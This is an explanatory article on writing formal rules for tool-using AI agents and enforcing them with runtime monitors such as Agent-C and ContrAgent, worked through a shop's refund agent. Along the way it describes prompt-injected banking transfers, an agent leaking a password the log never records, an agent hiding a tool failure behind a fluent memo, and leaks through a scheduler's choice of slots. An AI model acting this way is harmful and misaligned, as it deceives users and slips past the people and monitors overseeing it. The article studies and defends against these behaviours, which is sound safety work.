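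An ordering rule is often easier to write by looking backwards, as G(refund → O returned), where O ("once") means "at this event or an earlier one". De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note that formulas using only past operators can express the same properties as LTLf. Building the state machine that checks them can take exponentially less computation. Translating an existing formula into this form takes a lot of computation, so the shop should write the rule this way from the start.

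Ready-made predicates can fail to express the intended rule. In AgentLTL, Before(A, B) is true only if both tools are called and the first call to A comes before the first call to B. If the shop required Before(check_return, refund), a run in which the agent rightly refused a refund would break the rule because refund was never called, and the rule would not check any refund after the first.

### Rules that concern a single log

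The shop wants six rules, and each requires something that the simpler ones don't. The logics in the table largely follow a catalogue by Barke and Murali.

| Rule | What a checker needs | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the order total | One call and the order record | First-order logic with arithmetic |
| No refund comes before the return | The trace so far | Temporal logic |
| All refunds for an order stay within its total | Every refund for that order | Trace logic with sums |
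| No customer data goes to outsiders by email | The origin of each piece of text | Information-flow labels |
| A voucher's value doesn't depend on the customer's address | Two runs side by side | HyperLTL |
| At most 1% of runs end in a wrong refund | The probabilities of different runs | Probabilistic temporal logic |

First-order logic is enough to express the limit on a single refund. It has variables and the phrases "for every" and "there is", so the shop can write: for every order o and amount a, refund(o, a) → 0 < a ≤ total(o). A format check that only confirms the amount is a number would accept a £600 refund for a £60 kettle. The lower bound also matters, since some payment software might treat a refund of −£60 as a charge.

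A condition on the call alone can't enforce the ordering rule, because a £60 refund on order 4821 looks the same whether or not the kettle came back. If the order record has a "returned" field, a precondition can read it, but then the check depends on whoever updates the field. Plain LTLf is also too weak once a run covers two orders. It has no variables, so the return of a toaster would permit a refund for the kettle. The shop needs "for every order o, G(refund(o) → O returned(o))", which combines temporal and first-order logic.

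Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what this combination adds by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. In two of its banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but only in an email in the attacked run. They therefore wrote a rule that flags any transfer to a payee who hasn't appeared earlier in the account data. On runs by the model GPT-4o, it flagged 70.0% of the successful attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the attacks but also flagged 11 of the 25 harmless runs. Checking the history therefore removed almost half of the false alarms but missed some more attacks, and 6 false alarms in 25 harmless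 runs is still far too many for a bank that wants to block transfers automatically.

The logic also has clocks, so a rule can refer to elapsed time, whereas plain LTLf can only count events. If a rule says consent lasts 24 hours, an agent may export data 12 hours after the user agreed but may not perform the same export 48 hours after.

The ordering rule allows the agent to refund the kettle ten times, because once the kettle has been returned, the condition that it was returned earlier remains true. To prevent this, a rule must add up the refunds for order o and require that the sum never exceeds total(o) after any event. LTLf can forbid a second refund, but that would also forbid two legitimate partial refunds of £20 and £40. For a fixed limit of £60, a very long formula could in principle list every permitted combination of amounts, but no single LTLf formula works for orders of every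 size. De Giacomo and Vardi give a simpler example of how poorly LTLf counts. It can't express the rule that a trace has an even number of events.

Since several runs may involve the same order, the shop should keep one log per order for this rule, as well as one per conversation.

### Where the data came from

The rule about customer data depends on where an email's contents came from. Temporal logic can express "the email came after the agent opened the customer's record", but it can't express "the email contains something derived from that record" unless the log records what each piece of data was derived from. A rule against any outside email after the agent opens a record would protect the address, but it would also block every confirmation email. Searching outgoing text for the address would miss a description of the same place, such as "the blue house opposite the station".

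Information-flow rules use labels. The agent framework labels the record confidential when the agent opens it, and passes the label on to anything computed from it. The rule is then G ¬(external_email(m) ∧ confidential(m)), where m is the message. The framework can follow the label through each calculation in ordinary software, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's context shaped a given sentence. A cautious framework must therefore label everything the model writes after it has seen the record, which causes false alarms.

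The rule also needs a better definition of "outside". The kettle customer doesn't work for the shop, but she should surely be allowed to receive an email containing her own address. A label that identifies the person ("data about customer 17") lets the shop permit her data in messages to her and forbid it in messages to anyone else.

### Rules that compare runs

Labels can miss a leak in which no confidential text is transferred. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers slot 10 when her busy hour is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when the same hour is a confidential job interview. Both slots are free and neither message contains a secret, but anyone who knows how the assistant chooses slots can infer the interview.

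The shop has a similar worry about goodwill vouchers. Suppose two customers return identical kettles, and the agent sends £10 to the one in a rich postcode and £5 to the other. Each run looks fine alone. The rule has to cover pairs of runs, and Pandey and colleagues write it like this:

for all runs t and t′: if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and other harmless inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent may read. D selects the part of that context the agent may use given the purpose of the task, such as whether the customer has bought from the shop before. The output is obs(t), and α keeps only the part of it that is relevant to the policy, here the value of the voucher and not the greeting.

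A rule about sets of runs, or traces, is a *hyperproperty*. The classic example in security is noninterference, which requires any two traces with the same "low" inputs (those open to everyone) to have the same low outputs (*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, 2025). HyperLTL, a prominent logic for such rules, adds "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to temporal logic. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) presents a program that tests whether any set of traces can satisfy a HyperLTL formula, which lets engineers check whether one such rule implies another.

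Pandey and colleagues prove that no rule about single traces can replace the voucher rule. Any run compared with itself has matching inputs and matching outputs, so a single run always complies. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, which means it detects no violations.

They illustrated the result with nine language models as judges, each with 30 trials of the calendar leak. When shown one run at a time, eight judges approved every step of the leaking runs in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, objected in 3 trials, and in 1 of 30 trials of a harmless version. When shown both runs together, eight judges flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Approving the runs in the one-run test was correct, since each run was compliant on its own.

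The result of this check depends heavily on α. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in this way, and their first analysis found a significant signal. When they inspected the raw outputs, they saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted an incidental difference in wording. With the proper α, they found no leak in 80 runs.

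The shop can avoid most of this by not showing the model the customer's address when it chooses a voucher. More generally, Pandey and colleagues recommend producing each output from the authorised information alone. This requires an extra run, and the agent can no longer put the other information to good use.

Randomness complicates the rule, because the agent may offer the same customer £5 today and £10 tomorrow. The formula counts this as a violation, though nothing about her address has leaked. A fairer rule requires the probability of each voucher value to be the same whichever address is in the record. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' tool calls, uses a standard of this kind, probabilistic noninterference, as a reference point but doesn't claim to meet it. Testers can gather statistical evidence that an agent follows such a rule, but Pandey and colleagues prove that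 no finite number of runs is enough to decide this for every possible agent.

### Limits on probability

The shop may accept that the agent sometimes misreads a return record, as long as this is rare. Plain temporal logic can't express "rare". Under G ¬wrong_refund a single mistake is a violation, while one clean run is no evidence that mistakes stay below 1%. Probabilistic temporal logics such as PCTL put the limit into the formula:

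P≤0.01 [F wrong_refund]

This is true if the probability of ever reaching a wrong refund is at most 1%. To check it, one needs a model of the agent with a probability for each step, usually a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose the agent checks the return in 97% of cases, ends the case without a refund in 2%, and in 1% wrongly refunds without checking. Suppose also that after a check it misreads the result and pays wrongly 0.5% of the time. The probability of a wrong refund is then

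0.01 + 0.97 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%, so the agent breaks the 1% rule, although it would satisfy a 2% one. If ordinary code blocked every refund without a check, the first term would disappear and the risk would fall to about 0.5%.

Such an answer is reliable only if the model is accurate. Someone has to estimate the 97% and the 0.5% from past runs, and if the agent remembers earlier cases, a Markov chain whose states omit that memory may not describe its behavior. The shop could instead check the final outcomes of randomly chosen runs. About 300 runs with no wrong refunds would support the 1% limit at 95% confidence.

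Few researchers have used probabilistic models so far. Of the 38 studies that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 used temporal logic and one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic models. This is odd because language models are random by design, though for many rules a plain check in code is simpler and stronger.

Barke and Murali's catalogue also includes the rules that an agent may use a confirmation code only once and that a sub-agent may hold no permission its parent lacks. A more speculative rule is that an agent should drop a belief once it has seen evidence against it. Expressing this rule requires a logic of knowledge and belief.

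### Harm that the log misses

A rule can only constrain events that somebody decided to record. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent whose log has two kinds of event, reading and sending. The rule requires the agent to answer any message from ABC unless it comes from a no-reply address. The agent reads a message from ABC, leaks a password and sends the answer. The log shows only "read, send" because it has no event for the leak, so the agent counts as having followed the rule.

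Adding "never leak a password" would cover this case but not the next one. Barke and Murali suggest that the specification instead list what the agent may do and treat everything else as a violation. The instructions behind the false police tip were a list of prohibitions that didn't mention forms. A list of permitted actions that left out submitting forms would have covered that case even if nobody had foreseen it.

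Forbidding actions by default means that somebody must extend the list of permitted actions whenever the agent needs a new tool. It also works only if every action passes through the software that writes the log. The list can't stop the agent from putting the password in the body of a permitted reply, so the shop still needs the rule about where text came from.

Sometimes the log has the right events but lacks details that a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues wanted to check that an approval came before every deletion. In one run from STAC, a collection of attacks that unfold over several calls, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and deletes the entry, and the rule correctly does not flag the deletion. But only 6 of STAC's 483 runs contain an explicit approval, and none of AgentDojo's 6,899 do. In the rest, the rule flags every deletion. Neither collection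 records clock times, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test the 24-hour rule.

One proposal is to record twelve fields for each logged event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number, and the state before and after. Extra fields would not be enough to check for approval in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and no one can approve anything after that. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation before changes, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain the user's permission before the change.

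### One run, two logs

Even a detailed log can be misleading, because someone has to decide how to turn a run into a list of events. Barke and Murali give the example of agents that acquire and release a shared resource. In the shop, this could be a lock on an order that prevents two agents from refunding it at the same time. The rule is that no agent may acquire the lock twice without a release in between.

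The main agent locks order 4821 and asks a payment sub-agent to issue the refund. The sub-agent locks the order, pays the refund, unlocks the order and reports back, and the main agent closes the case. The main agent never explicitly releases its lock, so the logging software must infer when the release happened. One designer treats handing over the task as the release, and another treats closing the case as the release.

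| Release at the handover | Release at the close |
|---|---|
| Main agent acquires 4821 | Main agent acquires 4821 |
| Main agent releases 4821 | Sub-agent acquires 4821 |
| Sub-agent acquires 4821 | Sub-agent releases 4821 |
| Sub-agent releases 4821 | Main agent releases 4821 |

The left-hand log satisfies the rule, but the right-hand log breaks it at the second line, where the sub-agent acquires a lock that the main agent still holds. A checker would correctly report opposite verdicts for the two logs, even though they describe the same run.

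Which log is better depends on what the main agent did in the meantime. If it only waited, there was never a risk of a double refund, and the right-hand log raises a false alarm. But two agents could have paid at once if it kept working on the order, and the left-hand log does not show that risk. Barke and Murali conclude that engineers must define how a run becomes a log as carefully as they define the rules, and treat this step as a "formal object in its own right". The shop could have the database that grants the lock write the lock's log entries, so that a release appears only when the database has freed the order.

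## Do the formal rules say what people meant?

A good log and a suitable logic don't stop anyone from writing the wrong rule. Suppose the shop's manager asks for "no refund without a return", and a developer or a language model turns this into

F returned ∨ G ¬refund

The formula is true of a run if the agent confirms a return at some point or never pays a refund. It passes every syntax check, uses only events that the shop logs, and accepts the kettle case. But it doesn't constrain order, so it also accepts a run in which the agent pays the £60 first and confirms the return afterwards. Because a return might still follow any refund, the formula has no bad prefix, and a runtime monitor couldn't use it to block a payment. If a customer keeps her kettle, the monitor can report a violation only when the run ends, after she has the money.

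The manager wanted (¬refund U returned) ∨ G ¬refund. Both formulas are well formed, so parsing cannot show which one she meant.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalise a refund policy from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its name contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't check that the card exists or who owns it. Unless the refund tool checks this, an agent could obey the formula in every run and still send the refund to a stranger's gift card.

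### How often models mistranslate

Measuring how often this happens requires an answer key. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides one for planning problems, with 145,918 short texts and a correct formal version of each. The texts describe robots that stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. From each text, the model must write the objects, the starting position and the goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning software.

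Software could read 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained on such pairs, reached 34.2%.

Zuo and colleagues judged correctness with a program that turns the model's file and the reference file into graphs, with a node for each object and each fact. The program adds any goal facts that the file omits but that must hold, then checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical. They proved that this test accepts a file exactly when it describes an equivalent problem, so a model isn't penalized for choosing different names. But many of the errors had little to do with the text. The models kept adding object types, which are common in published PDDL files but absent from the test's versions of two of its three domains.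 The 24.8% therefore partly reflects how the models format files.

Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, published in September, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had one model write PDDL files for Planetarium problems. Software checked each file, a planner tried to solve it, and a second model, the critic, compared it with the text. If anything failed, the first model received the feedback and had up to two chances to repair the file.

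| Model | Year | Correct from the text alone | Correct with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 2024 | 34.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% | 100% |

The repairs explain little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got at least 93% right on the first attempt. But the comparison with 2024 is inexact. Rosa and colleagues used about 60 problems per run, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5%. Their problems in these domains were also smaller, averaging about 18 facts, while about four-fifths of Planetarium's have more than 40.

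A shop's rules involve amounts and deadlines, and the evidence there is murkier. On problems with numbers and durations, files by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the checks in the loop in 93% to 100% of cases, but matched the reference file in only 7% to 25%. That match is very strict, and a correct file that encodes the problem differently would fail it. So the true error rate is unknown, and the critic can't settle it. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on 13, which is about what a coin would achieve. (In their main experiments the critic was the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.)

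### Getting the rule right at the start

The manager's sentence was ambiguous, and the easiest way to resolve it is to ask her what she meant. She probably can't read temporal logic, but she can judge a specific case. A program can search for a run that one candidate formula accepts and the other rejects, describe it to her in plain words, and use her answer to eliminate one formula. For example, the question might be, "The agent pays at ten and confirms the return at four. Is that allowed?"

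There is little evidence on how well this works. Rosa and colleagues told their models to choose the most literal reading of an unclear text, and they leave dialogue with the user to future work. Barke and Murali suggest checking an agent's instructions for vague orders such as "resolve the issue", which don't specify what evidence is enough or which actions need approval. Such a check would at least help the shop find the instructions it needs to ask about.

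Another remedy is to split the requirement into parts. For a refund, Barke and Murali propose that the agent establish that the order exists, that the item is eligible, that the return has arrived, that the amount is valid, and that everyone who must confirm has done so. The manager can check a list like this line by line and is more likely to notice a missing line than a missing clause in a long formula.

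Each part can still be wrong. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits instructions in this way and illustrates it with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but it books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from the 15th. The system's rules correctly reject the trip. However, the rule for the dates is "check-in ≥ arrival" instead of "check-in = arrival", so it would accept a hotel booking that starts on the 20th and leaves the traveller without a room for four nights.

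Companies often have a written policy already, and a model can draft the rules from it. Kamath and colleagues gave τ-bench's retail policy to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and enforced the resulting rules on a small agent model, Qwen3-8B. The agent followed the policy in all the ordinary retail tasks and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as under hand-written rules. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include superfluous checks. The equal scores are encouraging for anyone with a clear policy, but they show only that the two sets of rules had the same overall effect on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. The rules could still differ on a case outside those tasks, such as a fraudster with someone else's gift card.

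### Testing a rule before relying on it

People can test a rule as they test code, by running it on traces whose verdict they already know. The kettle trace wouldn't expose the faulty formula at the start of this section, because the correct formula accepts that trace too. A trace with the return check and the refund swapped would expose it, because the faulty formula accepts that trace when it should reject it. The shop therefore needs examples of runs to forbid, which are harder to think up, as well as runs to allow.

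Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, automate some of this for specifications that a language model writes in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each specification must pass three tests before the final proof:

1. Dafny can read it, and its types fit together.
2. The proof fails once they strip out its substance. If an empty proof still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
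3. The proof fails once a model plants a plausible mistake in it. If it still succeeds, the specification can't tell good work from bad.

Moon and Varshney also hide the code from the model while it writes the safety property. Suppose the shop's payment code accidentally allows refunds of up to twice the order total. A model that has read the code might write "refunds never exceed twice the order total". The proof would succeed, but only because the rule contains the same bug. Instead, they give the model only a description of the actions the agent can take and a template of properties to fill in. They then lock the property, so a later step that uses the code to build the rest of the specification can't weaken it.

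The method was tested in four runs, on two agents, with the code either hidden from the model writing the specification or visible to it. Hiding the code made little difference for a file-reading agent that suited the template. The specification written with the code in view included a few details from it but wasn't circular. The other agent retrieved documents, and the template had no fields for what it did. Without access to the code, the model used an existing field as a stand-in, so the property still constrained something. With access, the model identified the mismatch and left the field blank. The property then required everything on an empty list to be permitted, which is always true. This specification passed all three tests and the final proof.

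The shop could make the same mistake if its rule capped events called "refund" but the payment software logged refunds as "credits". Moon and Varshney propose a further check that at least one possible run puts something on the list. The evidence is slim, but hiding the code from the model seems worthwhile. However, this only stops the model from copying the code, so it can't help when the model has misread the policy.

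### Facts that only a model can judge

A rule that matches its author's intention is still only as reliable as its predicates. Some predicates, such as "this message is confidential", need a model to judge them, because ordinary code can find a card number but can't recognize that a paragraph reveals next month's prices.

Suppose the judge recognises 95% of confidential messages, and the agent tries to send ten confidential messages outside the shop. If the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one message gets out is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A formally verified monitor would have the same failure rate, because it would apply the rule correctly but still rely on the judge's wrong labels.

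The meaning of such a predicate also depends on context. Barke and Murali give the example of a "busy intersection", which means something different in rush hour than at two in the morning. They suggest recording how predicates relate, for instance that rotten food is never safe to eat. The shop could record that any message with a card number is confidential, and let plain code override any verdict from the judge that contradicts this rule. Barke and Murali know of no general framework for reasoning with such fallible predicates.

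### What FormalJudge proves

FormalJudge, the system from the Paris example, combines model judgements with a proof. It breaks an instruction into small factual questions. Ordinary code answers the questions that can be settled from the log, such as what the price was, and a model answers the others, seeing only the relevant part of the trace. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, and the automatic solver Z3 checks whether the answers satisfy them.

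In one test, a user asked an agent to summarise an internal PDF about media ethics. The tool for reading the file returned an error, but the agent wrote a fluent policy memo anyway. FormalJudge found that the tool had failed and that the agent had given a substantial answer without telling the user about the failure, a combination its rule counts as deception. A model that gave a verdict directly classified the agent as honest, even when it reasoned step by step, but a model shown a few labelled examples also caught the deception.

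Zhou and colleagues write that the system produces "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic scores". In this case, the solver proved that "true and true and not false" is true, which a line of ordinary code could also have computed. The verdict is guaranteed only if the three answers are right. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, all three answers will be right in about 86% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also describe the system as immune to persuasion by the agent. This seems too strong, because a model reads the agent's words to decide whether the agent disclosed the failure.

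With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge still beat the same model's direct verdicts by 5 to 31 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the agent. It was most accurate at detecting deception, at 90% to 97%. For that benchmark, the researchers broke the agents' tools and expected to label a run deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge's rule is almost identical to that criterion, so this result mostly shows how well models answer the small questions once someone has supplied the right rule. Accuracy was 72% to 84% on a benchmark of general safety and 64% to 82% on one of everyday errands. The reference labels for those two came from frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures measure agreement between models more than agreement with people.

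Splitting the judgement has practical benefits even without the proof. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy, presumably because the questions were easy. Anyone who doubts a verdict can also check three short answers against the log, which is much quicker than checking a page of reasoning.

### Is specification the bottleneck?

Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe by formal methods. They support this with scores of 24.8% to 34.2% from Planetarium. They ran their main search in May 2026, but those scores belong to models from 2024. By September, newer models were scoring above 90% on small problems of the same kind. Dantas and colleagues had rated the evidence for seven of their nine main claims "Very Low", meaning that further studies would probably change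 the figures substantially, and these scores were out of date within four months. The scores were also an imperfect measure, because a planning problem describes one situation, while a safety rule must cover runs that nobody has thought of.

Two other studies support the claim better. Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to splitting up the instruction and extracting the facts. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, Dafny checked each part of the proof in under three seconds, and the serious failure came from a rule about an empty list. But both systems had easy things to prove, such as short formulas or properties of an agent with four kinds of action. Proofs about a large commercial framework could be another bottleneck.

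The claim seems right in a narrower form. Turning a clear text into a formula is quickly becoming easy, as Kamath and colleagues' experiment with the retail policy also suggests, but finding out what people want in cases their text doesn't cover remains hard. If the courier loses a returned kettle, the manager might well want to refund the customer's £60, but no model can learn this from a policy that never mentions lost parcels.

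## Can each action be checked before it takes effect?

Once the shop has a rule it trusts, a runtime monitor can check each tool call against the rule before the framework executes the call. The model can still propose any call, but the monitor can block those that break the rule.

### A refund proposed too early

Barke and Murali describe how a monitor handles an agent that tries to refund goods the customer hasn't returned. If the item is the kettle, the customer wants her £60 back while she still has it.

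| Step | The agent's request | On the monitor's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4821 | The customer has logged in, the order exists, and the return status is "not shipped" | Pass |
| 2 | Check the returns policy | New obligation: verify receipt of the return before any refund | Pass |
| 3 | Refund £60 | Required status "received", actual status "not shipped" | Block |
| 4 | Ask for confirmation of the return | The obligation is still open | Pass |

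The record briefly summarizes the run so far. It holds the facts established, their sources, the limits in force and the obligations still open. The request at step 3 had a real order number and a sensible amount, so it would have passed a format check. The monitor blocked it because of what was missing from the earlier steps.

Facts on the record should come from tool results, not from the model's own text. If the model writes "your kettle has arrived", that isn't evidence that it has. Facts also go out of date. In Barke and Murali's example, a calendar agent checks early in a long conversation whether someone is free, then books the meeting much later. A monitor should make the agent check again before booking.

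After the block, the agent made a new plan and asked about the return. It could do this because no money had moved. Once an agent has sent a payment or an email, no later step can undo it, and Barke and Murali recommend stopping or calling in a person in such cases.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, has the simplest design. A developer writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For the shop, the trigger could be a call to the refund tool, the condition an amount above £100, and the response a request for staff approval. The response could also be to refuse the call or end the run.

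Such rules are easy to read and quick to check. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the rules' conditions refer to the current execution context, so a rule about the order of events needs something else to remember earlier ones. Kekatos and colleagues note that AgentSpec has some rules that use history, and that a determined developer could probably encode more. According to Kamath and colleagues, the rules also have a different gap, because they can't refer to data held inside the tools, such as how a customer originally paid.

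### Steering the model toward a permitted call

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, translates all the rules into first-order logic and passes them to the solver Z3. Let Ψ stand for the rules and τ for the trace so far. When the model proposes a call c, Agent-C releases it only if

τ followed by c, together with Ψ, is satisfiable

This means that at least one continuation of the run would follow every rule. A test that required this of every continuation would reject almost everything, because an agent can nearly always break a rule later.

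The shop's ordering rule becomes "for every time t with a refund for order o, there is an earlier time t′ at which the return check for o gave 'received'". Suppose the agent looks up the order at time 0 and proposes the refund at time 1. The solver finds no return check before time 1, because the only earlier event is the lookup. Later actions can't change that, so Agent-C rejects the call. For facts that aren't in the trace, the makers of each tool supply small functions that read the tool's data without changing it.

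How Agent-C handles a faulty call depends on how much access it has to the model. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C has the model write the call piece by piece, first the tool's name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes it again. If the solver rejects the finished call, the model starts again from the tool's name. Companies such as OpenAI don't expose the word probabilities this method needs, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on retail tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Writing the call piece by piece wasted about 18 tokens (word fragments) per use of the agent, compared with about 257 for discarding the whole call and prompting again.

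If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error, which the model can read on its next turn. A call also fails if the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, which is the right default for a payment tool.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies so far, it still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. A trace counts as compliant as long as some continuation would satisfy the rules. If the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund, the solver allows the refund because an email could follow, but the model may then end the conversation without sending one. Agent-C marks the end of such a run as an error, and the proof about whole runs covers only runs that end without this error.

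They tested the system on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and added 34 in which the user tries to get round the policy. Across all 199 tasks, GPT-5 kept to the policy 83.7% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 77.4% to 100%. (Both models date from 2025.)

The 100% score and the reported 0% harm mainly show that Agent-C works as designed. Agent-C blocks whatever breaks its rules, and the 100% score counts broken rules. The 0% harm follows automatically, because a run counts as harmful only if it also violates the policy. A refund to a stranger's gift card would presumably count as compliant, since Agent-C's refund formula seems to allow it.

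The design of the checks doesn't determine their effect on task success. Kamath and colleagues report in their summary that GPT-5's success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Their separate results show rises from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, these average about 61% before and 64% after, so the gain may be closer to three points than four and a half.

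They also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a model that checks each call against the policy, which is written in English. The agent in this comparison was the open model Qwen3-32B. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary retail tasks, and the times are averages across retail and airline tasks.

| Guard | Kept to the policy | Kept to it and finished the task | Time per task |
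|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

AgentSpec made tasks about 23% longer and Agent-C about 44% longer. The team that built Agent-C also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test, and someone who knew AgentSpec better might have got better results with it. AgentSpec still finished slightly more of the airline tasks with this model (38.7% against 35.8%), but it let through some flight cancellations that the policy forbids.

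### Contracts and fast checks

In ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, each requirement is a contract with an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must supply and a guarantee of what the agent must then do. The shop could assume that the returns service gives valid statuses, and then require the agent to refund only returned goods. When something goes wrong, the report identifies the contract, the action and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, so an investigator can tell whether the fault lay with the returns service or the agent.

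Both parts are formulas in temporal logic on finite traces, extended with counts and amounts. ContrAgent doesn't go back over the whole trace at each call. After each event, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. Take the shop's ordering rule, φ = (¬refund U returned) ∨ G ¬refund:

| Event | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|
| Neither a refund nor a confirmed return | φ, unchanged |
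| Confirmed return | True, and nothing later can break it |
| Refund with no return yet | False, so ContrAgent blocks the call |

The work of checking each step depends on the size of the formula, not the length of the run. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, a typical check took about a tenth of a millisecond on a laptop. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it also removes the call from the trace. Otherwise, a blocked £60 refund would use up the order's refund limit, and the agent could never refund the customer.

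Xiao and colleagues tested the system live, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The written procedure allows some of the tasks and forbids others.

| Guard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
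| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is what one would hope for from a check that doesn't rely on the model. (The weaker agent completed fewer of the allowed tasks, 68%.)

The same contracts did worse on recorded runs by 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the library. To test this, they supplied the monitor with perfect information about the most influential fact, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, and the share of unsafe runs caught rose only to 75.4%.

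ContrAgent checks each contract separately, which is fast but can miss an action that makes the contracts impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one rule requires a refund for every confirmed return, and another forbids any refund after the agent flags a customer for fraud. If the agent confirms a return and then finds a brick in the box instead of the product, it can't flag the customer and still satisfy both rules. ContrAgent would allow the flag, block any later refund and record a failure when the session ends. Agent-C checks all the rules together, so it would refuse the flag because no later actions could satisfy them. The agent could then report the fraud only after issuing the refund. The rules need an exception for fraud, but ContrAgent's test for conflicting contracts wouldn't reveal this in advance, because an ordinary run satisfies both.

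### Block, warn or stop?

AgentLTL, a rule language by Elkoussy and Perez, also checks a proposed call against the trace so far. They used it to compare two ways of responding to a violation. Under "block-and-warn", the framework refuses the call and explains why, but lets it through if the model repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the framework ends the run after three violations of the same rule. They tested seven models on procedures with loops, branches and lists that used made-up arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model and setting.

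Compliance was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model followed every rule in a run. Block-and-warn raised the average score of five models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 0.60 to 0.87), but slightly lowered it for the two models that had scored highest without enforcement. Three models scored lower with soft-block than with no enforcement, because a model can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended.

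Block-and-warn would be a poor choice for refunds, because the refund goes through if the model repeats the request. Models rarely repeated a blocked request in these tests, but the shop should worry about one that does. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run partway through a transaction can leave records that disagree with each other. For instance, if the shop's agent is stopped after the payment but before the order record changes, the next agent may see the refund as unpaid and pay it again.

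### Estimating the chance of a violation

The monitors described so far act only when a call would break a rule. ProbGuard and AgentGuard are designed to act earlier, by learning a model of states from past runs and estimating the chance that the current run will end in a violation. ProbGuard intervenes when its estimate passes a threshold.

The calculation works backwards from the bad outcome. If h(s) is the risk in state s, and P(s, s′) is the share of past runs that went from s to s′ next, then

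h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · h(s′)

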